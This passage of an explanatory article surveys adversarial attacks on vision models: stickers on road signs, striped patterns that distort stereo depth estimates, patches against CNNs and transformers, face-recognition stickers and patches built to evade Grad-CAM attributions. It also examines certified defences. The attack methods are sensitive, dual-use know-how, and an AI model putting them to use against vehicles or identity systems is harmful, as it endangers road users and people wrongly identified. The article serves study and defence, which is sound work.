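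In tests of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. But one attack succeeded every time against one function of a commercial system, although its original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. So a low average across cars doesn't mean that any particular car is safe.

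Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low rate is a feature they call spatial memorization. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the sign no longer matters, for example because the car has driven past it. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but a car with spatial memorization can stop in traffic for a minute and still have the sign stored.

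This makes it much harder to hide a sign, because a single correct detection stores the sign in the car's memory. The stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. The same memory makes it easier to get a car to register a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough.

Suppose the car has n chances to detect the sign, and the pattern works on each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of success is then

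hiding a sign: pⁿ
making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has ten independent chances to see a sign, a sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it all ten times only 35% of the time, while a false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time will fool it at least once 65% of the time. Successive video frames look alike, so real chances are not independent and the difference will often be smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues take memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeed 6.6% of the time or less, even when their designers have full access to the model.

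If stickers hide a sign from the detector in nine frames out of ten, the car can still respond correctly because it stores the sign from the tenth. This memory doesn't change how the detector weighs the stickers in any one frame, and in this example the detector gives them a great deal of weight. The stickers may have failed against commercial cars because of memory, poor transfer between models, or both. These failures are good evidence that the published stickers are less dangerous on the road than their laboratory results suggest, but poor evidence that the models in these cars disregard stickers as people do.

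### Stripes and distance

Some visible patterns cause errors without being optimised for a particular model. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026), a University of Florida news release, describes a study of stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two cameras side by side. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found that plain black and white stripes can make an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is.

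An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and the difference in pixels is called the disparity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, derives the basic relationship, in which distance is inversely proportional to disparity:

z = f · b / d

Here z is the distance, f the focal length of the cameras in pixels, b the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. Disparity is larger for nearer objects. To measure d, the software takes a small area in the left picture and searches the same row of the right picture for the best match.

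On a surface with varied detail, one match is usually better than the rest. On a fence with regular upright bars, the software finds a good match at every bar. *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on patches that disturb stereo vision, expresses this with a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when pixel x in the left picture resembles the pixel d places along in the right one. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

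C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

and several disparities fit about equally well.

For example, if two cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels view a striped surface 10 metres away, the true disparity is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels in the picture, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels fit just as well, and these correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres. The software can't tell from the stripes which disparity is right, so a slight difference in brightness or a little noise can determine which one it picks.

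In one of the Florida tests, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of an autonomous vehicle behind it then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team reports the same weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. The release doesn't give the size or frequency of the errors. The researchers are due to present the study in November at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

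Other studies suggest that repetition alone is not always enough. When *DepthVanish* filled a small patch with a simple repeated pattern, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, close to the true distance of 7 metres. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully structured pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists repeated blocks, dense gaps and sharp detail as the three most important features of patterns that disturb depth estimates, and tested such a patch with real cameras on a ground vehicle. However, the University of Florida release reports that a small pattern can be enough if placed strategically. The results may differ because stereo software also uses the area around an ambiguous spot to choose between matches, and the surroundings of a small striped patch on a detailed surface help it more than those of a striped wall.

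The toaster sticker worked because classifiers had learned from photographs to give certain patterns a high score for "toaster". With the stripes, the ambiguity is in the two pictures themselves, so it would exist even for a matching algorithm that had never been trained. People's two eyes face the same geometry, but people can also judge a car's distance from its familiar size and its position on the road. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same problem without an attacker.

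Rampazzi's team designed defences for the matching problem instead of just training the models on more striped pictures. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid settling on a wrong distance. For AI-based systems, they modified the models to respond differently to such patterns, and they tested the approach in simulations and on a real vehicle.

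## How can a small region outweigh the rest of the image?

The toaster sticker doesn't cover the banana, so VGG16 still receives the pixels of the whole fruit. The way a network combines the parts of a picture helps explain why the label changes anyway.

### Averaging local scores

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, then across the results, layer after layer, until a coarse grid is left. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, ResNet-50 ends with a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a long list of numbers called local features. The network averages each feature over the 49 cells, and a final layer multiplies the averages by learned weights to produce the logits.

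Averaging and multiplying by weights can be done in either order. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use this to work out what each cell would answer by itself. They apply the final layer to every cell separately, which gives each cell its own score for every label. The average of these local scores is the logit that the network would have computed anyway. (VGG16 has extra layers in place of the average, so for VGG16 this is only an approximation.)

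Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch covers two of the 49 cells. In the other 47, "banana" scores 3 and "toaster" 0. In the two patch cells, "toaster" scores 100 and "banana" 0. The averages are

toaster: (2 × 100) / 49 ≈ 4.08
banana: (47 × 3) / 49 ≈ 2.88

If every other label has a negligible probability, the softmax function turns this difference into a probability of about 77% for "toaster". Almost every cell has a higher score for "banana", but the average depends on the total score, so one cell with a score of 100 adds about as much as 33 cells with a score of 3.

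Capping every local score at 10 leaves the banana scores unchanged, but lowers "toaster" to 20 / 49 ≈ 0.41 and its probability to about 8%.

Real networks are less simple, partly because the regions their cells draw on overlap. Each cell in ResNet-50 draws on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole picture, although pixels near the region's centre matter far more than the rest. A patch can therefore affect cells some distance away. Xiang and colleagues added patches covering 3% of the image to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The share of cells whose top label was wrong rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole mislabelled 99.9% of the pictures. They also found that some cells had extremely large scores for the wrong label, as in the invented example.

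The 59.9% figure is for pictures without a patch. Most cells in an ordinary photograph would be classified wrongly on their own. Averaging presumably works because the evidence for the right label adds up across cells, while the errors are spread over many labels.

### How far local evidence can go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that just average local scores. They took ResNet-50 and shrank many of its filters to a single pixel, so that each local score depends on a square of the picture 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. These networks, called BagNets, have no information about the squares' relative positions, so five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does.

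Much of ImageNet can be solved from small fragments of each image. The BagNet that used squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture, had the right label among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Each score belongs to one square, so Brendel and Bethge could see which squares counted most. Fingers against a greenish background are strong evidence for "tench", a large fish that anglers like to hold up in photos. Lettering is strong evidence for "book jacket". Both the 33-pixel BagNet and VGG-16 labelled one picture of a miniskirt "book jacket", apparently because it contained prominent letters. Nobody had designed those letters to mislead a network, but they outweighed the skirt much as the sticker outweighs the banana.

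Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge blanked out several regions of an image at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of blanking each one alone. In a BagNet the two are equal. In VGG-16 they were similar when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant regions in more complicated ways. When pictures were scrambled to keep their textures but not their overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such pictures much harder to recognise.

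Deeper networks also rely on many of the same regions. When Brendel and Bethge blanked the hundred small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet rated highest, about an eighth of the picture, ResNet-50's average confidence in its original label fell to 26%. Blanking the regions chosen by the best of four standard methods, all with full access to ResNet-50, lowered it only to 38%.

One experiment replaced every local score in a BagNet with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, accuracy stayed within three or four percentage points of the original. So on ordinary photographs, counting the squares that support a label works nearly as well as adding up their scores. A patch exploits the size of the scores, which the BagNet hardly needs to classify those photographs.

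### Drawing attention in a transformer

A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, which divides the picture into 196 squares, computes three lists of numbers for every square in each attention layer: a query, a key and a value. It then updates each square by mixing the values of all the squares:

new_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i is the query of square i, k_j and v_j are the key and value of square j, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight a_ij is high when the key of square j matches the query of square i, and the weights for each query add up to one.

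In the 49-cell example, every cell had a weight of 1/49 whatever it contained, so the patch needed enormous scores. In a transformer, the weights also depend on what is in the picture. If all 196 squares match a query equally well, each has a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch then raises its own square's match score by 10, that square's weight rises to 99%, and the other 195 share the remaining 1%.

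Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* why one patch can draw attention from many queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch moves its key towards the queries, that key can become the best match for most of them.

To test this, they made patches the size of a single square and put them in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They optimised a new patch for each picture and counted any wrong label as a success. Without patches, ViT-B labelled 85.0% of the pictures correctly. Patches from an ordinary search cut this to 3.1%, and patches from a search that also rewarded drawing the model's attention cut it to 0.1%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0% with the ordinary search, though a patch in the centre might have reduced it more.

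Since the ordinary search did most of the damage to ViT-B, these figures alone don't prove that attention is the cause. An experiment on DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, better isolates the effect of attention. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized patches only to draw attention in the first transformer layer to one position under the patch, without taking DETR's output into account. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture cut mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, from 54.4 to 2.1. They left out detections that lay mostly on the patch, so the loss came from objects elsewhere. Three other versions scored between 10 and 30 with a patch, compared with 53 to 57 without one.

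Two other studies from about the same time also reported that patches draw a transformer's attention. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, one of these studies, by Gu, Tresp and Qin, found this effect with an ordinary patch search that didn't explicitly target attention. The patches that Kazoom and colleagues made for ViT-B/16 in 2025 show that such models are still vulnerable, but we can't tell from the patches' success rates how much of the effect comes from attention.

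### Is the patch more salient than a real object?

Brown and colleagues argued that because each training photograph has only one correct label, a network has to learn which item is the most salient. They thought the patch exploits this by being "much more salient" than objects in the real world. They also expected an object detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the picture normally. The DETR result makes that expectation look doubtful, although Lovisotto and colleagues designed their patches to suppress other objects.

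Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, dispute the claim about salience. Their patches were 42 pixels wide and covered about 2% of a 299-by-299-pixel image. Like Brown and colleagues, they trained each patch on random images and positions, but they didn't rotate, resize or print it. Each step of their search raised the logit of the target class and lowered the logit of the current top label.

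In one experiment, researchers made patches for 14 target classes and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures, where it would seldom cover the main object. When the patches' pixel values were limited to the range an image can hold, Inception-v3 gave the target class as its top label in 74.1% of cases, and with at least 90% confidence in 28.3%. Without that limit, the target was the top label in 89% of cases.

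How well a patch worked depended heavily on its target class. The "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability above 90% for most kinds of picture, but the "volcano" patch rarely got above 30%. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that classes that depend on overall structure are harder to fit into a small patch. That would make sense if a patch works mainly by supplying local evidence.

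They then tried to find out which parts of a patched picture had led the network to its answer. They repeatedly changed all the pixels slightly in the direction that most favoured the original label, until the network gave that label again. In one picture, a patch had made the network label a sports car an "iPod" with 98% confidence. The correction mostly strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings and barely changed the patch, although one might expect most of the correction to fall on the patch if it mattered most to the network.

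Karmon and colleagues repeated this on 1,400 pictures with in-range patches and located the 42-pixel window in each that had received the most correction. This window overlapped the patch in 5.4% of cases when they measured correction by total change, and in 0.6% when they measured it by the largest single change. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so by this test the patch was hardly more salient than any other part of the picture.

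### Why a gradient can miss the cause

This test is flawed because the gradient measures how much the answer would change if a cell changed slightly, not how much that cell contributes to the answer now. In the 49-cell example, the two patch cells supply the entire toaster score. But the average gives every cell the same weight, so a one-point change to the banana or toaster score has the same effect in any cell. A correction that followed the gradient would therefore be spread evenly over the grid, with only 2/49, or 4%, of it in the patch.

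The gradient at a real patch may be small even if removing the patch would change the model's output, because the search that produced the patch has already pushed it towards a point where small changes bring little further gain. In transformers, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the value vectors. A gradient can therefore largely miss how a patch draws the model's attention.

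Karmon and colleagues' result suggests that strengthening the original object is often the easiest way to restore its label, but it doesn't show that the patch contributed little to the wrong label.

Other gradient-based methods highlight the patch itself. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, used guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels while ignoring negative influences. In pictures with the toaster patch or LaVAN patches, the pixels it marked as influential generally clustered densely around the patch, whereas in ordinary pictures they were more scattered.

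Pictures like these are attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that a method credits for the model's output. These maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows which parts actually caused the output. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2019) realised that patches provide a test. If a network labels a picture correctly until someone pastes in a patch, and nothing else changes, the patch must have caused the error.

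They tested Grad-CAM, a popular method that calculates how much each cell in a late layer supports a label:

G_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Here A^k_ij is the value of feature k in the cell at row i and column j, and α_k is the average slope of the label's logit with respect to that feature. Grad-CAM multiplies this slope by the feature's value, so for "toaster" in the 49-cell example it would highlight only the two patch cells.

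When ordinary patches covered 8.2% of the picture, 76.3% of the Grad-CAM heat map's total for the target class fell on the patch. Subramanya and colleagues then changed the search for patches to also penalise a high total there. The new patches still produced the target class in 77.9% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, down from nearly 100%. But only 6.8% of the map's total fell on the patch, less than its share of the area, so the map no longer showed that the patch was causing the prediction.

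The new patches were harder to hide from a method that slides a small box across the image and records how much the score falls when each part is covered. On a network specially trained to produce accurate Grad-CAM maps, the share of the map on the patch fell from 37.9% to 3.2% with Grad-CAM, but only from 80.4% to 31.6% with the sliding box. That 31.6% is still nearly four times the patch's share of the image area.

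Much of the dispute is therefore about what "salient" means. If it means that the patch contributes far more to the score than other regions of its size, then the large local scores that Xiang and colleagues measured and the Grad-CAM results for ordinary patches support Brown and colleagues' claim. If it means that small changes to the patch would have an especially large effect, then the evidence from Karmon and colleagues goes against that claim.

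### Taking away a region's influence

Defences are another way to test the explanation. If a patch works because a small region contributes too much to the model's output, limiting each region's contribution should restore the right label.

Hayes painted over the patch with colours from the surrounding pixels. Given the location of a toaster patch covering 2% of the picture, this method undid 97.1% of successful attacks on VGG-19. It undid 66.2% when the patch covered a quarter of the picture, presumably because so much of the original was gone.

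When the program had to find the patch from the guided backpropagation map, it did nearly as well against small patches, but it also misclassified 12% of clean pictures. When Hayes let the LaVAN attack change the same 2% of the pixels but scatter them over the whole picture, the defence's success rate fell from 98.0% to 4.6%. The defence failed because it couldn't find changes that no longer formed a patch, so this result doesn't count against the idea that a region can contribute too much.

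Because attackers can adapt, researchers now prefer defences that come with a proof. They report both clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test pictures that the defended classifier labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which they can also prove that no patch of a given size would change the correct label, whatever its position or content. *MRCert* (2026) also reports how often the defence recovers and certifies the right label for pictures in which a patch has already fooled the undefended model.

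Clipped BagNet limits the local scores of a BagNet, using the same basic idea as the cap in the worked example. But a capped patch can still change the prediction if the evidence for the object is weak. If "banana" scored only 0.3 in each of the 47 cells, its total would be 14.1, while two capped patch cells would give "toaster" 20.

PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, uses a BagNet with 17-pixel squares, so a patch can affect only a limited block of cells. For each label, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, finds the block with the most evidence for that label and leaves it out of the total.

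The proof is short. Let e be the evidence for "toaster" in the block that the patch controls, and t the evidence for "toaster" everywhere else. PatchGuard removes the block with the most toaster evidence, e′, which is at least as large as e. What is left is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

So however high the scores in the patch are, the total for "toaster" is no more than its score from the rest of the picture, which is zero in the original 49-cell example. "Banana" loses the two cells under the patch and two more that PatchGuard removes. The remaining 45 cells score 3 each, for a total of 135, so "banana" wins wherever the patch is.

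PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., 2022) works with any classifier and masks parts of the image itself. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes its two rounds. In the first, PatchCleanser masks one region at a time, with positions chosen so that at least one mask covers the whole patch. If the classifier gives every masked copy the same label, PatchCleanser accepts that label. If one copy's label differs from the majority, PatchCleanser begins a second round, adding another mask to that copy in each position in turn, and accepts the differing label only if it never changes.

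This defense is guaranteed to work on any picture that the classifier labels correctly with every possible pair of masks. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch, leaving a clean picture with two masks on it, which the classifier labels correctly. The right label passes on the copy whose first mask already hides the patch.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compared these defences on ImageNet, for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and added one of their own:

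| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B/16 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Without any defence, the same ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 84.8%. The BagNet defences have much lower clean accuracy because their classifiers can use only small squares of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that PatchGuard's clean accuracy falls further as the patch it has to guard against gets larger.

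PatchCleanser provides the most informative results on why patches work, because it leaves the classifier's way of combining evidence unchanged. The classifier labels 62.1% of the pictures correctly no matter which two regions are hidden. In most pictures, then, the rest of the image contains enough evidence for the right answer, and the classifier can use it once the patch is hidden. One small square can draw most of a transformer's attention, but transformers also cope better when a region is missing. With ResNet instead of the transformer ViT-B/16, the figure was only 53.0%.

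CertMask has the highest published figures here, but they come from its own designers and need checking. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the masked copies get different labels, CertMask picks a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. As described, this rule seems able to fail when a patch doesn't change the label on one of the copies where it is still visible. The right label would then appear seven times, and CertMask could choose a wrong majority label. PatchCleanser's second round of masks prevents this, so its 62.1% is the safer figure for now.

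Masking is also slow. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser may have to run the classifier 666 times to certify one picture, once for each mask and once for each of the 630 pairs. Lyu and colleagues stress that CertMask's computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows with the square. But CertMask needs many more masks, and its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a patch 32 pixels wide and the 48-pixel masks used in the table.

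### Training on covered pictures

Engineers can also try to train a classifier to rely less on any one region, but ordinary adversarial training does little to achieve this. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested it in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, using digital versions of the eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers. The best adversarially trained face-recognition model was right less than 70% of the time with no attack, and less than 40% of the time against strong eyeglass attacks. A second method, which classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer, was right less than 20% of the time against the glasses and just over 60% of the time against the stickers.

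Wu and colleagues think these methods prepare a model for the wrong kind of change. The models had learned to resist small changes spread over the whole picture, and they did much better against those. So Wu and colleagues trained new models on pictures with a rectangle pasted in, choosing its position and contents to cause as much error as possible. They report that these models resisted the glasses, the stickers and toaster-style patches far better, although the training included neither glasses nor stickers shaped like the ones on the signs.

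Covering part of a picture during training can also help. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two classifiers for German road signs. With normal training, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test pictures, because the classifiers often misread a sign once masks covered part of it. After mask-aware training, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The visible part was enough on more than half of the signs, so lack of information can't have been the main problem. The normally trained classifiers had probably never learned to ignore a blank rectangle, even though nobody had optimised it to mislead them.

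## Does the patch carry features of the class it triggers?

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser restore the right label without using information about what the patch looks like, so they don't explain why one pattern raises the score for "toaster" and another doesn't. The pattern might contain parts of a toaster, something that often appears beside toasters in the training photographs, or something unrelated that also raises the score. A patch can also trigger its target label without containing any evidence for it, if the target already has the second-highest score and the patch lowers the right label's score below it.

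### Likeness to the target

The toaster sticker looks somewhat like a toaster, and Karmon and colleagues say that the 2017 patches generally resemble their targets to some extent. They noticed the same in their own patches, many of which contained fur, eyes or the rough overall shape of the target class, especially when the pixel values stayed within the range an image can hold. The search was not designed to produce a resemblance, so it must have come from what the network responds to.

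Patches that must work anywhere may be more likely to carry features of the target class. Karmon and colleagues also made patches for a single photograph and a single position. When they shifted one of these by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed in another photograph unless they moved a border of the surrounding picture with it. A patch made for any image can't depend on its surroundings like this, so parts of the target class are obvious candidates for its content.

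Faint perturbations of the whole image can also carry features of their target. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* found that perturbations aimed at a chosen label tended to add features of that label. Untargeted perturbations, which aim for any wrong label, tended to contain an inverted copy of the photographed object, which weakened the evidence for it. When only the part of these untargeted perturbations inside the object's outline was applied, the average accuracy of four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. The part outside the outline lowered it only to between 61% and 69%.

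The black and white rectangles on the stop sign look nothing like a speed limit sign, but some of the evidence for that class could come from the stop sign itself.

A patch that merely looks like the target class has very little effect. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) used real photographs of the target class as patches on ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 gave the target an average probability of 0.24%, or 0.18% when the patches were cut from the centre of such photographs. An equal split across the 1,000 labels would give each 0.1%. This is a much broader control than the single toaster picture used by Brown and colleagues, and the results agree. If an optimised patch works by showing features of its target, it must show them far more strongly than an ordinary photograph does.

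### An ordinary sticker in the right place

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ordinary decorative stickers instead of designing a pattern. They chose only where to put the stickers on a face and how far to turn them. The stickers could go on the forehead, cheeks or chin, but not over the eyes or mouth.

The search needed only the names and scores that a face-recognition model returned. It tried a batch of placements, kept those that most reduced the score for the right person, and tried new ones nearby. It also calculated how the sticker would bend on a curved cheek. A successful search took several hundred queries.

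Wei and colleagues tested three stickers on three networks, using 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections. Depending on the combination, the stickers made the network name the wrong person in 43% to 82% of the photographs. They made it name a chosen target in 30% to 51%, but the target was always the person the network had already ranked second. This is much easier than impersonating people picked at random, as Sharif and colleagues tried to do with printed glasses.

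The stickers also worked on real faces. When nine people turned their heads in front of a camera, one network gave a wrong name in 93% to 98% of the video frames, and the other two in 82% to 91%.

The sticker can't contain the features of the person the network names, because the same sticker produces different names on different faces. Its effect depends on how it combines with the face underneath. On nearly every face where the sticker worked, the successful positions formed one or more clusters, but across all faces they were spread fairly evenly from forehead to chin. Successful positions could be hard to find. With one sticker and one network, a standard evolutionary search found one on 29% of faces, an improved search on 76%, and a nearly exhaustive search on 80%.

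The picture on the sticker still mattered somewhat. Wei and colleagues report that stickers with colourful patterns or some facial features worked better, particularly when the attack could succeed with any wrong name. The model may use a drawn eye on a cheek as evidence about the face, even though nobody designed the sticker for that purpose.

They also tried adversarial training. Training the networks on faces with the same sticker later used in the attack lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points, while training on a different sticker lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. The networks had learned something about one particular sticker, but not that stickers in general don't identify the wearer.

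The method also worked outside face recognition. A well-placed sticker made a YOLO detector miss or misread Chinese road signs in roughly 84% of 1,000 test pictures. With a sticker on a pair of jeans, a search for similar clothes returned jackets.

### Working out what a patch means

A patch made pixel by pixel is often full of fine texture that nobody can put into words, which makes it hard to learn from. Casper and colleagues therefore made patches with an image generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They searched for a change δ to the generator's internal numbers that minimises

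E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_targ) + L_reg(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

As in the toaster search, the average is taken over photographs x, transformations t and positions l. A is the picture with the patch in it, C is the classifier, and the loss L falls as the target class y_targ becomes more probable. The last term, L_reg, penalises fine-grained patterns. In some versions it also rewards a patch for looking realistic and resembling some definite class other than the target.

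These disguise terms directly test whether a patch has to look like its target. For each version of the method, Casper and colleagues collected 250 patches that the network did not label as the target when they were shown alone. Many still produced the target label when pasted into other pictures.

The disguises weren't perfect. One patch for "pufferfish" looked clearly like a crane, and the network classified it as one when it filled the whole image. But its colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that this resemblance stood out more once they shrank the patch and the crane's finer details faded. They add that a likeness is much easier to find once you know the target.

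Patches that made ResNet-50 label bees "fly" contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network might classify a bee with coloured balls as a fly. But the circles may be incidental, and the error might be caused by some fine pattern that nobody noticed.

To find out, the researchers looked for an ordinary object with the same visible feature as the patch and pasted a photograph of it into a picture of a bee. They call this a copy/paste attack. When they added a traffic light to one such picture, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". Adding a blue object could also change the network's label from Indian elephant to African elephant.

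The two bee pictures differ only in the traffic light, so adding it must have caused the change. The traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, so it contained no hidden pattern optimised to produce the label "fly". The test is therefore stronger evidence of an association inside the network than a plausible description of a patch would be.

The association between traffic lights and flies depends on what else is in the picture. When Casper and colleagues generated images to maximise the network's output for the fly class, without starting from a picture of a bee, they saw little that resembled a traffic light. Patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies also looked different from those that worked on bees. The coloured circles may only shift the network's output from one insect to a similar one.

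The evidence is also selective. For each attack, the published examples are the six pictures out of 50 in which the pasted object most increased the model's confidence in the target class, and the researchers usually tried up to ten objects. The traffic light also covers part of the picture, and if it hides some of the bee, "fly" is a natural next answer.

### Everyday objects as patches

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, let a program find the objects, which allowed a much larger test. For each pair of classes, the program:

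1. made ten artificial patches with an image generator and recorded the features they produced in a late layer of the network;
2. searched 265,457 existing pictures for the 300 with the most similar features, leaving out any for which the network ranked the target class among its top ten labels;
3. pasted these 300 pictures into photographs of the original class and kept the ten that most increased confidence in the target.

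The researchers did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes the network most readily confused with each. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of cut-outs from photographs of the target class, selected just as strictly. Pictures that the network didn't classify as the target therefore worked about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target.

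Making a model mistake one kind of thing for a completely different one was much harder. When the researchers tried to get ten types of clothing classified as ten traffic-related classes, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although the artificial patches usually did. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also describes attacks between dissimilar classes as possible but more difficult. An everyday object can change the model's answer when two classes are already close, but it rarely outweighs the rest of the picture as the toaster sticker does. These experiments don't show whether the artificial patches exaggerate features that also occur in photographs or contain patterns that ordinary objects lack.

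Casper and colleagues trace the associations they found to two causes. One is bias in the training photographs. A picture of a cat made the network label envelopes "carton", presumably because people like to photograph cats sitting in boxes. A picture of young children made it label a bicycle built for two "tricycle". A cat is a reasonable clue that a carton may be nearby, though it isn't a feature of a carton in any ordinary sense.

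The other cause is the way the network represents images. It associated black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network's internal features represent the two things in each pair as equivalent. People can see that the bird and the whale are both black and white, but they need more than color to call something a whale.

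### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a classifier will learn anything that predicts the label, whether or not it makes sense to people. They write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

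E_{(x,y)∼D} [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where D is the distribution that the pictures and labels come from. In words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

A useful feature is robust if, for some γ above zero, it still points the right way after the worst permitted change:

E_{(x,y)∼D} [ inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to x, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0.

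For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the permitted changes can lower it by 0.2 in every picture, the average stays positive at 0.3 and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 0.9, the average falls to −0.4 and the feature favours the wrong class.

To find out whether classifiers use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a new label and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the picture to that class. A person would see, for example, a normal picture of a dog labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and with a version of ImageNet that has only a few broad classes.

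| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, labels were changed by a fixed rule, so every dog might become a "cat" and the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned only from this content would have got nearly all the test photographs wrong, but the trained network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

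Many adversarial examples may transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Other researchers have questioned how widely this explanation applies. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations by Nakkiran that did not transfer and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one model's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should learn good general representations from them alone.

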